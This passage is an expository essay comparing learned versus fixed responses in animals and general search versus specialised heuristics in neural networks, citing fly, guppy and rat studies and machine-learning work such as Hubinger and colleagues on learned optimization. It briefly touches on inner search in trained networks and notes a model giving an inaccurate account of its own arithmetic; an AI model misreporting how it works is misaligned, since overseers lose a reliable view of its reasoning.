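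A fixed set of skills can't fully explain the training studies, though at face value it fits them best. In the earlier thought experiment, only that view predicted that people who had practised many tasks would learn an unrelated one no faster. But the people who sorted cars and added numbers to letters acquired skills they hadn't had before. A fixed set can explain this only if it includes some way to make new skills, and then it is no longer fixed in the relevant sense.

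Most of the evidence fits the idea that general intelligence makes specialised skills. People rely on instructions and attention at first, they need both less after consistent practice, and most of their gains don't spread to other tasks. But in the thought experiment, practice improved the process that makes skills, and there is little evidence that training does this to any large extent in adults. People seem to get better at learning mainly by collecting skills that they can reuse in later tasks. Reading, for example, is a specialised skill that takes years to build, but it makes everything a person can learn from a book easier to learn.

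## How fast must the world change before learning beats fixed responses?

The people who kept noticing the old letters after the swap had a stored skill that no longer fitted the task, and they needed thousands of trials to replace it. Inborn responses are even harder to replace, since natural selection may take many generations to change them. But an animal that has to learn its responses makes mistakes at first and needs a brain capable of learning.

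In 1991 the biologist David Stephens showed that whether learning pays in a changing world depends on when the change happens. Change between generations favours learning because it makes inherited responses unreliable, but change within a lifetime works against learning because it makes experience unreliable.

Imagine a bird that lives for ten days and eats one colour of berry each day. On any day, either the red or the blue berries are nourishing, and the others are mostly water. One bird hatches with a preference for the colour that served its ancestors best. Another picks at random on the first day and then eats whichever colour was nourishing the day before. On average, they get this many good meals:

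| Which colour is nourishing | Inborn preference | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Always red | 10 | 9.5 |
| One colour for a bird's whole life, random for each generation | 5 | 9.5 |
| Red on 90% of days, in random order | 9 | 7.9 |
| Either colour, at random every day | 5 | 5 |

Learning wins only in the second row, where the past is a poor guide across generations but a good one within a life. In the third row, a bird that kept count over many days would get more than 7.9 good meals, but never more than 9. In the last row there is nothing to learn, so even a small penalty for learning makes it the worse option, as *On the Evolution of Learning* points out.

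How often the best colour has to change depends on how quickly evolution catches up. Suppose that after each change, a new inborn preference takes 20 generations to spread, and until then the birds get no good meals. If the best colour changes every k generations, birds with inborn preferences lose an average of 10 × 20 / k good meals per generation. Learners lose half a meal on their first day. If their brains cost them another half, they lose one meal in every generation, and the two kinds of bird do equally well when

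200 / k = 1, or k = 200.

So learning can beat fixed responses even if the best colour changes only once in 150 generations. But if the brain uses up 3.5 meals instead of half a meal, the best colour must change at least once in 50 generations for learning to do better.

### Flies in two kinds of changing world

Dunlap and Stephens (2009) noted in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* that there were still few hard facts about how learning evolves. They tested the theory by controlling the two kinds of change separately. Fruit flies first tasted two foods, one of them bitter, and later chose where to lay their eggs. By choosing which eggs would produce the next generation, the researchers could vary how often the same food was the right choice from one generation to the next, and how often the bitter taste was a correct warning.

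In theory, flies should learn when experience is right more often than the best fixed choice. If orange is the right food in 70% of generations, a fly that always chooses orange is right 70% of the time. Learning is then worthwhile if the bitter taste is a correct guide 90% of the time, but not if it is correct only 60%. Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) reported in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that, as predicted, the reliability of the fixed choice and of experience together determined whether learning evolved after 30 generations.

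In a second experiment, she varied how reliable smells and colours were. After 40 generations, flies from populations where smells had been reliable learned about smells better than about colours, and the reverse was true where colours had been reliable. The flies still learned the details from experience, but evolution had changed what they learned most easily, which is an inductive bias.

Experiments like these are still rare. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) also warn in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that "change" is defined differently across models, so the models' thresholds aren't always comparable.

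### Too many situations to store

Learning can also beat fixed responses when nothing changes between generations. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled an animal that may face more situations than it can store responses for. Its memory has a fixed number of slots, and evolution determines how many hold inborn responses and how many the animal can fill and refill during its life. The animal forgets a learned response if it doesn't meet the situation again soon enough.

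Take an animal with ten slots in a world of 1,000 situations. An inborn response earns 1 point, a learned one 0.9 and a guess 0.5. With ten inborn responses, the animal is prepared for 1% of situations and averages

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505 points.

Suppose the animal uses all ten slots for learning and meets the same five situations for long stretches before moving on to others. It remembers a situation for ten steps, so the chance that it still knows the current one is 1 − (4/5)^10, or about 89%. It averages about 0.86 points. If there were only ten situations, ten inborn responses would do better than learning, because they would earn a full point every time.

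The animal still needs some regularity within its life. If it met one of the 1,000 situations at random at each step, it would almost never remember the current one, and learning would do no better than the inborn responses. The model also assumes that an inborn response and a learned one take up the same space, which nobody has measured.

Larger or more frequent environmental changes don't necessarily lead to more learning. In the simulations in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, once learning had evolved, how fast and how many times the animals learned didn't depend on the size or frequency of the changes.

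### What does it cost to be able to learn?

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki's fly experiments measured the drawbacks of being able to learn. Each generation of flies spent three hours with orange and pineapple food, one of which contained bitter quinine. The flies then chose between the two foods without quinine, and the researchers bred from the eggs laid on the food that hadn't been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit each generation, so no fixed preference could help for long. Within two dozen generations, the flies learned faster and remembered longer. They also got better at avoiding a smell that preceded violent shaking, so evolution had improved a fairly general ability.

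Kawecki reports in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that these flies did worse in other ways. When larvae had to compete with a standard strain for scarce food, ordinary flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their trials, while the good learners made up only about 55% in theirs. Females from the learning lines also had 15% shorter lives, though wild flies rarely live long enough for this to matter much. Conversely, flies bred to age slowly or to grow on poor food became worse at learning.

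The ability to learn put those flies at a disadvantage whether or not they used it, and using it may add another. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) made flies learn a new lesson every day for 24 days, with little food. From about the twelfth day, the good learners laid fewer eggs than relatives that didn't have to learn. Flies from ordinary lines had the same daily contact with quinine and showed no such drop, so the stress of the procedure can't easily explain it. But the decline was clear in only two of the five learning lines, and it could have a cause other than lower energy. The flies had learned to avoid each fruit in turn, so they may have become reluctant to lay eggs on either.

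Larger brains also have drawbacks in guppies. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported that two generations of breeding for brain size had produced lines whose brains differed by about 9% relative to body size. Large-brained females did better on a test of telling two symbols from four. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19% fewer offspring in their first brood.

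Not every learner is at such a large disadvantage. *What are the costs of learning?* reports that wasps bred to learn quickly lived as long and reproduced as well as others. Their faster learning faded once the breeding programme stopped, which suggests a small disadvantage that those measurements missed. In the berry example, learning with such a small disadvantage would be worthwhile even in a world that changes very slowly.

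### Do clever animals survive better in the wild?

In 1921 people in Swaythling, near Southampton, saw blue tits opening milk bottles to drink the cream. By 1949 birds were doing this in hundreds of places in Britain and Ireland. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews records of thousands of such inventions. Birds and primates with larger brains for their body size tend to invent more. The link remains after correcting for biologists watching some species much more than others, but brain size explains only about 13% of the variation in birds and 13% to 18% in primates.

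Animals that are better at inventing solutions don't always survive longer. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023) tested 143 wild mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded how long they lived through the dry season. Mice lived longer if they quickly learned to push open a door to get home, or quickly found a way around a transparent barrier to reach food. Mice that were better at opening lids to get food died sooner. A combined score for all the tasks didn't predict survival.

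I wouldn't rely heavily on any one of these links. Only 13 of the 135 mice failed to open the door on their first attempt, and the analysis of the barrier task covered just 31 animals. The differences may also have little to do with learning. A bold mouse might open more lids because it isn't afraid of a strange object, and die sooner because it isn't afraid of predators. Heavier mice did better at the barrier, so good condition could help with both the task and survival. Across species, a rich diet could support a large brain and also give animals more time to try new things.

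Breeding experiments avoid much of this problem because the researchers choose which animals have large brains. When Kotrschal's group released 4,800 of their guppies into artificial streams with predators, large-brained females were 13.5% more likely to survive than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to males' survival. This is better evidence that the benefits of a larger brain can outweigh its disadvantages, though these fish didn't have to learn about a changing environment.

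### How learning can produce an instinct

If the right response stays the same for long enough, evolution can replace a learned response with an inborn one. Learning may even speed this up, an idea that James Mark Baldwin proposed in 1896 and that biologists now call the *Baldwin effect*.

In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan used a simulation to show how learning could guide evolution. Each simulated creature had 20 switches in its brain, and only one of the 2^20 possible settings, about a million, worked. A creature with 19 correct switches was no better off than one with none. Genes fixed about half of a creature's switches, often wrongly, and left the rest open. The creature could try up to 1,000 random settings of its open switches, stopping if it found the right one.

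Without learning, evolution would have to find the one correct combination of switches by chance, because a near miss earns no reward. With learning, a creature with ten correct switches and ten open ones has only 2^10 = 1,024 settings to try, so it has a 62% chance of finding the right one. About three creatures in the starting population of 1,000 had no wrong switches. They tended to have more offspring, and the offspring with fewer open switches usually succeeded sooner. Creatures didn't pass on what they had learned, but over the generations the genes set more of the switches correctly.

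The process slowed down before it was complete. A creature's chance of reproducing was proportional to

1 + 19 × (trials left when it succeeds) / 1,000.

Going from eight open switches to seven raises the average from about 15.2 to 17.6, a gain of 15%. Going from five to four raises it from 19.4 to 19.7, a gain of less than 2%. Once learning is quick, making the answer inborn adds little. The simulation also used the conditions most favourable to learning, because every partial solution was worthless. If partial solutions had helped, evolution could have improved the switches gradually without learning.

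Mery and Kawecki tested the idea with real flies. They bred some populations to lay eggs on orange and others on pineapple. In half of the populations, the flies could first learn that the other fruit was bitter. Learning slowed the evolution of an inborn preference for orange but sped up that of one for pineapple.

Kawecki suggests this happened because the flies already liked orange slightly better. Learning probably affects undecided animals most, since those with a strong preference either don't need it or never try the alternative. Suppose one fly starts out biased against the right fruit and another starts out undecided. If learning raises the share of eggs the first lays on that fruit from 40% to 50%, and the second's share from 50% to 75%, the gap between them grows from 10 points to 25, so selection can act on it more strongly. If learning raises two other flies' shares from 60%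 to 82% and from 70% to 86%, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4. Learning can therefore hide inborn differences as well as expose them. Kawecki's explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

### When should an animal stop planning?

During its life, an animal can choose actions by predicting their results or by repeating those that have worked before. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain uses both methods and follows whichever gives the less uncertain estimate of how good an action is.

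The planning system learns what each action leads to and searches through the possible results. It makes good use of limited experience, but each step of the search can add errors. The habit system stores only a running estimate of how good each action has been. It needs much more experience to become accurate, but it requires no search.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner's uncertainty after n trials is 2 + 20/n, where the 2 comes from errors in the search, and the habit system's is 100/n. The two are equal at n = 40, and after that the habit system takes over. But if the world changes so often that only the last 20 trials are relevant, the planner's uncertainty stays at 3 and the habit system's at 5, so the animal should keep planning however long it practises.

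This rule compares accuracy and ignores the time planning takes. In 2011 Mehdi Keramati and colleagues proposed a version closer to the break-even rule, in which an animal plans only if the better decision is likely to be worth the delay.

Psychologists distinguish planning from habit by making a reward less attractive, a method called *outcome devaluation*. In an experiment that Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets. Some received 100 pellets in training and others 500. Adams then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them, away from the lever, with a drug that caused nausea. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer produced pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about the results of pressing it. The rats with less training pressed it less than similar rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with more training kept pressing about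 as much as before.

The habit system's stored estimate explains this, because it included how good pressing was but not the fact that pressing produced sugar. A planning system would have predicted the pellets and stopped pressing. More practice doesn't always produce a habit, though. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods often still respond to devaluation after long training. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's model, this is because the habit system has more to learn, so it takes longer to become accurate.

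### People are harder to turn into creatures of habit

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty reported a similar effect in people, who pressed buttons for snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. People trained for one day then pressed less for that snack, but those trained for three days kept pressing. In 2018, however, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five experiments in which longer training did not make people keep responding for rewards that had lost their value, and a later study across several laboratories also found no overall effect of training length.

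One possible reason is that a few hours of practice are too little for an adult. Another is that people in a simple experiment have plenty of time to think about what they want. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues had people spend several days practising which key to press for each symbol, then changed some of the pairings. People with enough time pressed the new keys correctly. When they had to respond within about half a second, they often pressed the old ones. The habit was still there, but people could override it by planning when they had enough time.

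People can also keep part of an old skill without noticing. *Inhibitory control hinders habit change* describes people who became faster at responding to the more predictable parts of a sequence. After the sequence changed, they only partly lost their old expectations. The test didn't devalue a reward, so it shows that learned expectations persist, but not that people keep pursuing something they no longer want.

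### How long does a specialist stay useful?

The break-even rule can include the risk of change. If there is a chance h after each use that the task will change, a specialist lasts for 1/h uses on average. On average, it repays its build cost if

1/h > B / (g − s).

The specialist in the first example, which took 100 minutes to build and saved 4 minutes per use, is therefore worth building if the chance of change is below 4% per use. At 2%, it lasts for 50 uses on average and saves 100 minutes overall. At 10%, it lasts for 10 uses on average and loses 60 minutes.

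This calculation leaves out the possibility that a specialist may keep running after it has stopped being useful, as happened with the overtrained rats. If it runs ten more times and wastes 5 minutes each time, those 50 minutes must be added to the build time, and the specialist is worth building only if the chance of change is below 2.7%. A quick way to notice that the task has changed, or to let slower reasoning take over as Hardwick's volunteers did, can make a specialist worth building in a less stable world.

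A skill can be worth building even for a task that changes every week, if it is used a thousand times a day. Parts of a task may also change at different rates. When only the details keep changing, it can be better to build a specialist for the stable part and learn the rest as needed. Dunlap's flies inherited a tendency to learn about smells, which stayed useful for 40 generations, and each fly learned for itself which smell to avoid. The road planner similarly prepares the layout once and updates travel times separately.

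## Do trained neural networks learn a general method or many special ones?

Evolution can give an animal fixed responses or a brain that works out its own, and training can produce either kind of solution in a neural network. Training usually relies on *gradient descent*, which makes many small changes to the network's parameters to reduce its errors. These changes are chosen only for their effect on the errors, so a network that does well might contain one general method, a bundle of special rules, or both.

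### Why training might produce a search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training would produce a network that itself searches. A few rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a search would add nothing. In chess or Go, most positions are new, so it helps that search has to deal with only one position at a time, an advantage Jones later noted in Hex.

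Their toy model measures the work of finding a good answer in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training supplies P bits of work. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs uses up f(x) of them, and the rest goes into rules for N different situations. Each situation then benefits from

(P − f(x)) / N + x bits.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 5, which raises the total only from 100 bits to 102.5. With 50 situations, the best choice is x = 25, which raises the total from 20 bits to 32.5, and most of the training goes into the search.

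The formula assumes that a rule for one situation is useless in every other, much as Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about energy did. If the situations share structure, as the tasks in Baxter's bound do, one rule can work in many of them, so the advantage of search shrinks.

A short search program that can solve any maze also takes less space than a list of every turn in one long maze. Hubinger and colleagues therefore thought that strong pressure towards short solutions might produce a general maze solver even if training used only one maze. A penalty on running time would have the opposite effect, because it favours doing the work during training and storing the results as rules.

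Gradient descent also has to build a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partly built one may perform no better than none. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated creatures faced the same difficulty with their 20 switches. Search is easier to learn for a larger network, or for one that can save intermediate results.

### The case against inner search

Ivan Vendrov's 2022 essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that compactness matters much less than this suggests. Programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, and the shortest program is often a search. An extreme example is sorting a list by shuffling it until it is in order. The program is tiny, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

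A neural network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory. A shorter method doesn't make the network any smaller, and a search uses up steps the network could have used to run better rules. Vendrov therefore expected networks to learn something more like a "diffuse bundle of heuristics", except on tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as finding the way through random mazes.

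One commenter replied that more parameter settings produce simple behaviour than complex behaviour, so training is more likely to arrive at simple behaviour even without any reward for short programs. Wentworth also disagreed, partly because by "search" he meant his general-purpose search, while Vendrov meant a process that compares many candidates. An engineer who considers a dozen designs and otherwise relies on analogies is searching in Wentworth's sense but hardly in Vendrov's.

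### How many training tasks before a network stops memorising?

Experiments on small networks provide some evidence. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) studies *in-context learning*, in which a network learns a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters.

Each of their tasks was a hidden list of eight weights, w. An example consisted of eight random numbers, x, and a target,

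y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

The network saw up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict each target from the examples before it. Training used a fixed set of M tasks, with new numbers and new noise each time. The researchers varied M from a handful to about a million and tested the networks on tasks outside the set.

They compared each network with two ideal predictors. The first, a memoriser, stores the M training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. The second uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates each task's weights from the examples and works for any task of this kind.

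A version with a single weight shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks have weights of 1 and 4, and a new task has a weight of 2. The examples are x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. Of its two stored tasks, the memoriser finds that a weight of 1 fits far better, so for x = 3 it predicts 3. With the noise level from the experiment, ridge regression estimates the weight as

(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) = 1.90,

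and predicts 5.7. The right answer is 6.

Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of adding more data from the same tasks changed at a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, extra data made a network more like the memoriser, while above it extra data made the network more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks almost as well as possible.

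This is surprising because training rewarded only performance on the training tasks, and the memoriser would still have done slightly better on those than the networks above the threshold. These networks also did better on new tasks than a memoriser with deliberately blurred memories, so they weren't simply remembering the training tasks imprecisely.

Doubling the number of weights per task from 8 to 16, and again to 32, roughly doubled the threshold each time, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalising large parameters also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

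The networks became general only within one task family. Ridge regression is itself a specialised method that can't be used to play chess or translate a sentence. The experiment shows how a network goes from storing individual tasks to learning a method for the whole family, but it doesn't show that enough variety would produce one method for everything.

### A general method that disappears

More training can also make a network switch from learning from context to using stored knowledge. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed networks eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, then asked them to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from them. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the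 labels instead.

The researchers tested which method a network was using by randomly assigning the labels 0 and 1 to the characters. This made stored labels useless, so only a network that learned from the examples could beat chance. Another test removed the matching pictures, so only stored labels could help.

Learning from the examples appeared first and then faded, while stored knowledge slowly grew. The networks' errors on the training data kept falling throughout, so developers who watched only those errors would have missed the decline. An earlier study found no decline under the same conditions because it stopped after 500,000 training steps, whereas most of these runs lasted up to 50 million.

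The network does the same amount of computation whether it copies or memorises, so the break-even rule can't explain the change, even though it resembles a person who at first works out each answer and later remembers it. Singh and colleagues suggested that copying depends on an imprecise match between pictures, which leaves a small error that memorising can remove. The change came later when the network had more characters to learn. Penalising large parameters seemed to prevent it, but then the network stored almost nothing.

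Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that a small, two-layer network ended up using a hybrid method. It used the stored link between a character and its label, but gave the label only if that label appeared in the input. The network was correct 98.7% of the time when the right label was present but next to the wrong character, and did little better than chance when the right label was absent.

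The researchers then put the finished network's second layer into copies saved earlier in training. This hardly changed the behaviour of copies saved after the first stage of training, so the switch from one method to the other must have happened in the first layer. The two methods compete, but they also share parts, and in this network the slow growth of the hybrid helped learning from context to appear at all. Learning from context lasted when the input contained exactly the same picture as the one to be labelled, rather than another drawing of the same character, which fits the idea that imprecise matching makes it fade.

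### Accuracy against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains both the threshold and the disappearance as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Memorising is more accurate on the training data, but a memoriser has to contain every training task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. The general method stays the same size, which is why a network can learn it first.

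They describe a network's predictions as a mixture of the two methods. After N steps of training, the balance between them is

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (accuracy gained by memorising) − (complexity added by memorising),

and the memoriser's share of the mixture is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)). The first term is the evidence in favour of memorising, which builds up more and more slowly. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs, and they adjusted it for how strongly a network penalises complexity. They fitted only three numbers, which set that penalty and how fast the evidence builds up.

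Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, memorising improves accuracy by 0.1, and its extra complexity counts as 10. Then η = 0.1 × √N − 10. The memoriser's share is less than 1% after 2,500 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 99% after 22,500. If more training tasks double the complexity, the 50% point moves to 40,000 steps. If the improvement in accuracy also halves, it moves to 160,000.

In three kinds of task, including regression and drawing coloured balls from urns, the formula predicted the networks' answers almost perfectly without access to their parameters. It also fitted wider networks, which memorised more because the penalty for complexity was smaller.

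In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many training tasks. This contradicts one finding of Raventós and colleagues, that networks above the threshold only became more general with longer training. The threshold might therefore only be the point where memorising takes longer than anyone is willing to train. Raventós and colleagues tested this by training small networks four times as long, and the threshold didn't move, but such a test could miss a slow enough drift. Under the formula, general behaviour could also last practically forever if the two methods give nearly the same answers.

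Small networks are useful here because researchers know every training task and can calculate the ideal predictors. Nobody can do this for a large language model, since it isn't clear what counts as one task in a collection of web pages. The experiments show that task variety, length of training and network size can each change which method a network learns. We can't use them to determine whether a particular language model is above or below a threshold, because a figure like 16,384 depends on the task and the network.

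Language models also combine stored facts with learning from context, but the networks in the 2023 experiments did this well only if training stopped at the right time. Ordinary text may help preserve both abilities because it contains a few common words and many rare ones, so copying from context remains useful for the rare words long after a model has memorised the common ones.

### Arithmetic with a bundle of rules

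Researchers can study what a large model has learned by looking inside it and interfering with its parts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) did this with four language models, the largest of which had 70 billion parameters. The models had to answer arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any steps.

The researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced the output of a single component with its output on another sum, and checked whether the answer changed. In this way they found a set of components that explained 96% of the smaller Llama model's performance. In the later layers of this set, where the answer formed, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for good results.

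Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One was active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and made all those answers slightly more likely. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. Together, a few rough rules can pick out an exact answer. If one rule makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another numbers that end in 8, and a third numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, only 158 fits all three.

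Switching off the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off the neurons for several rules that applied to the same sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of other neurons. In another of the models, the rules already accounted for most of the accuracy at the earliest stage of training at which the model was good at arithmetic, so they hadn't replaced an earlier general method.

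The test favoured rules in one respect, because these models read a number such as 226 as a single unit. They couldn't easily add or subtract digit by digit, as children learn to do. A model that reads digits separately might learn a different method.

A newer model also combined partial answers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. Some of the same components were active in other tasks that required addition, so even a set of rules can have parts that serve more than one task.

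### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is closer to the conditions in which Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to learn search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that suggests moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. They left out the engine's separate search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

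They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker one couldn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network works this out by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens there until White's next turn.

To test this, the researchers changed one detail of each position, such as adding a piece, and copied the network's internal values for a single square from the changed position into the original. When they did this for the square of the later move, an effect of average size would reduce the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. Copying the values for most other squares had far less effect. The researchers also found a connection that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the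 first. The connection's value is one of about 1.5 million, and setting it alone to zero had an effect nearly as large in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

These results are good evidence that the network considers a future move, but it could do that by following one line of play without comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

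Special rules can still override the result of look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer, but a different move, usually a quieter one, ranked first by the end. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice. The earlier interventions had similar effects here, so the look-ahead was still working. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to counteract its bias towards safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

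So a single network can contain both a search and a bundle of rules, much as one of Vendrov's commenters expected. But the search isn't general in Wentworth's sense. It uses components that follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks, and nobody has shown that it can be directed at any goal other than winning at chess. The network's training also strongly favoured search, because the network learned to match moves that the full engine had found by searching.

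### Do reasoning models search or follow routines?

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This lets it save intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues thought would make search more likely. The written working shows such models trying an approach, identifying a mistake and going back. But they may have learned when and how to do this as a routine.

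In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models on a game in which players combine a few numbers to reach a target. One improved much more than the other, and it had often checked its work and backtracked even before this training. The other caught up when the researchers trained it on examples of these habits before training it on the game. Examples that reached wrong answers worked about as well as those that reached correct ones, so the model must have learned the habit of searching rather than a store of solutions.

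Training may also let a model find in one attempt a solution that used to take it many. The same year, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. This suggests that training had mostly made it easier to find solutions the models could already reach. That isn't a general limit on such training, because Mingjie Liu and colleagues then trained a small model for longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the original never solved in any of its attempts.

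All of these were small models by today's standards. A larger model's written reasoning may not show whether it is searching, because a model's account of its method can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, rather than the two pathways they had found in the model.

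## Do general AI models beat specialised ones at the specialists' tasks?

Researchers can find out which methods a network uses by looking inside it. To find out whether it does a job better than a system built for that job, they have to give both systems the same task, and the result depends on what they measure.

Cost comparisons can easily leave out training. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and answers a trillion requests, training adds a tenth of a cent to each request. For a specialist that costs $1 million to train and answers a million requests, training adds a dollar to each. But a company that adapts an existing general model pays only for the adaptation, so its specialist can be far cheaper than one built from scratch.

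Tools also complicate the comparison. A language model that can run a chess engine plays as well as the engine. That may be all its user needs, but the engine, a specialised system, is still choosing the moves.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, propose a measure of how much accuracy a system loses by being general. For a set of tasks, each with its own specialist,

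generalizability cost = average of (specialist's accuracy − generalist's accuracy).

In their illustration, an agent that books only flights is right 95% of the time, while one that also books hotels, restaurants and events gets 80% of flights right, a loss of 15 percentage points. If a hotel specialist scored 85% and the same generalist 75%, the average loss over the two tasks would be 12.5 points. A negative result means the generalist is better. The measure leaves out prices. It also tests each specialist only on its own task, so it doesn't count the generalist's performance on tasks that have no specialist.

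### Finance models in 2023

In 2023 Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model, on a mixture of financial and general text. Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared BloombergGPT's published results with those of GPT-4 and of much smaller models that other researchers had trained for a single task. The scores are out of 100.

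| Task | BloombergGPT | Single-task model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of financial news | 51 | 84 | 86 |
| Tone towards a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 87.1 | 88.1 |
| Tone of tweets about shares | – | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| Sorting headlines | 82.2 | 95.4 | 86.0 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 82.7 | 56.7 |
| Finding how named things are related | – | 56.3 | 46.9 |
| Questions about financial reports | – | 68.9 | 78.0 |
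| Linked series of such questions | 43.4 | 61.2 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks they had in common, and the average generalizability cost across all five was −16 points (a negative cost means GPT-4 did better). Against the single-task models the cost was +2, although GPT-4 scored higher on five of the eight tasks. Without the name-finding task, it would have been −1. An average like this is a poor guide to whether a specialist is worth having for any one task.

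The −16 also isn't purely an effect of breadth. Zhang and colleagues meant to compare an agent trained on one task with a similar agent trained on all of them, but GPT-4's lead over BloombergGPT may come from its size, as Li and colleagues suggest.

The model that was best at finding names used a conditional random field, an older statistical method for labelling the words in a sentence. It scored 82.7 after training on agreements like those in the test, but only 17.2 after training on general text. GPT-4 scored 36.1 without seeing any examples, which was far below the specialised model trained on similar agreements but well above the same model trained on general text.

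Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, explain BloombergGPT's results by a trade-off between generality, accuracy and simplicity. They argue that a more general system must be less accurate at a fixed level of complexity, but that a more complex general system can still be more accurate than a simpler specialist. This fits the evidence that BloombergGPT did better than earlier general models on financial tasks and then lost to GPT-4 on most of them. But they assumed the shape of the trade-off rather than measuring it, so their account can't be used to predict when the next general model will overtake a given specialist.

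### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) offers a closer comparison, between OpenAI's own models. It describes o1-ioi, a version of the reasoning model o1 that OpenAI adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

The adaptation added extra training on programming and a hand-designed selection procedure. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and ran them on test inputs it had also written. It grouped programs that gave identical outputs, then ranked the groups with a formula tuned on earlier olympiads. Like the human contestants, it could submit 50 programs per problem.

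The system scored 213 points out of 600. Choosing 50 of the same candidates at random would have scored about 156, so the selection procedure helped, but a gold medal required about 360. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system would have scored 362, so it had written enough good programs for a gold medal but the procedure didn't select enough of them.

OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions, chosen from about 1,000 candidates per problem. It did much of its own checking. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the outputs of the two. It learned to do this in training. The only selection rule that people added was to submit the 50 attempts on which o3 had used the most computation.

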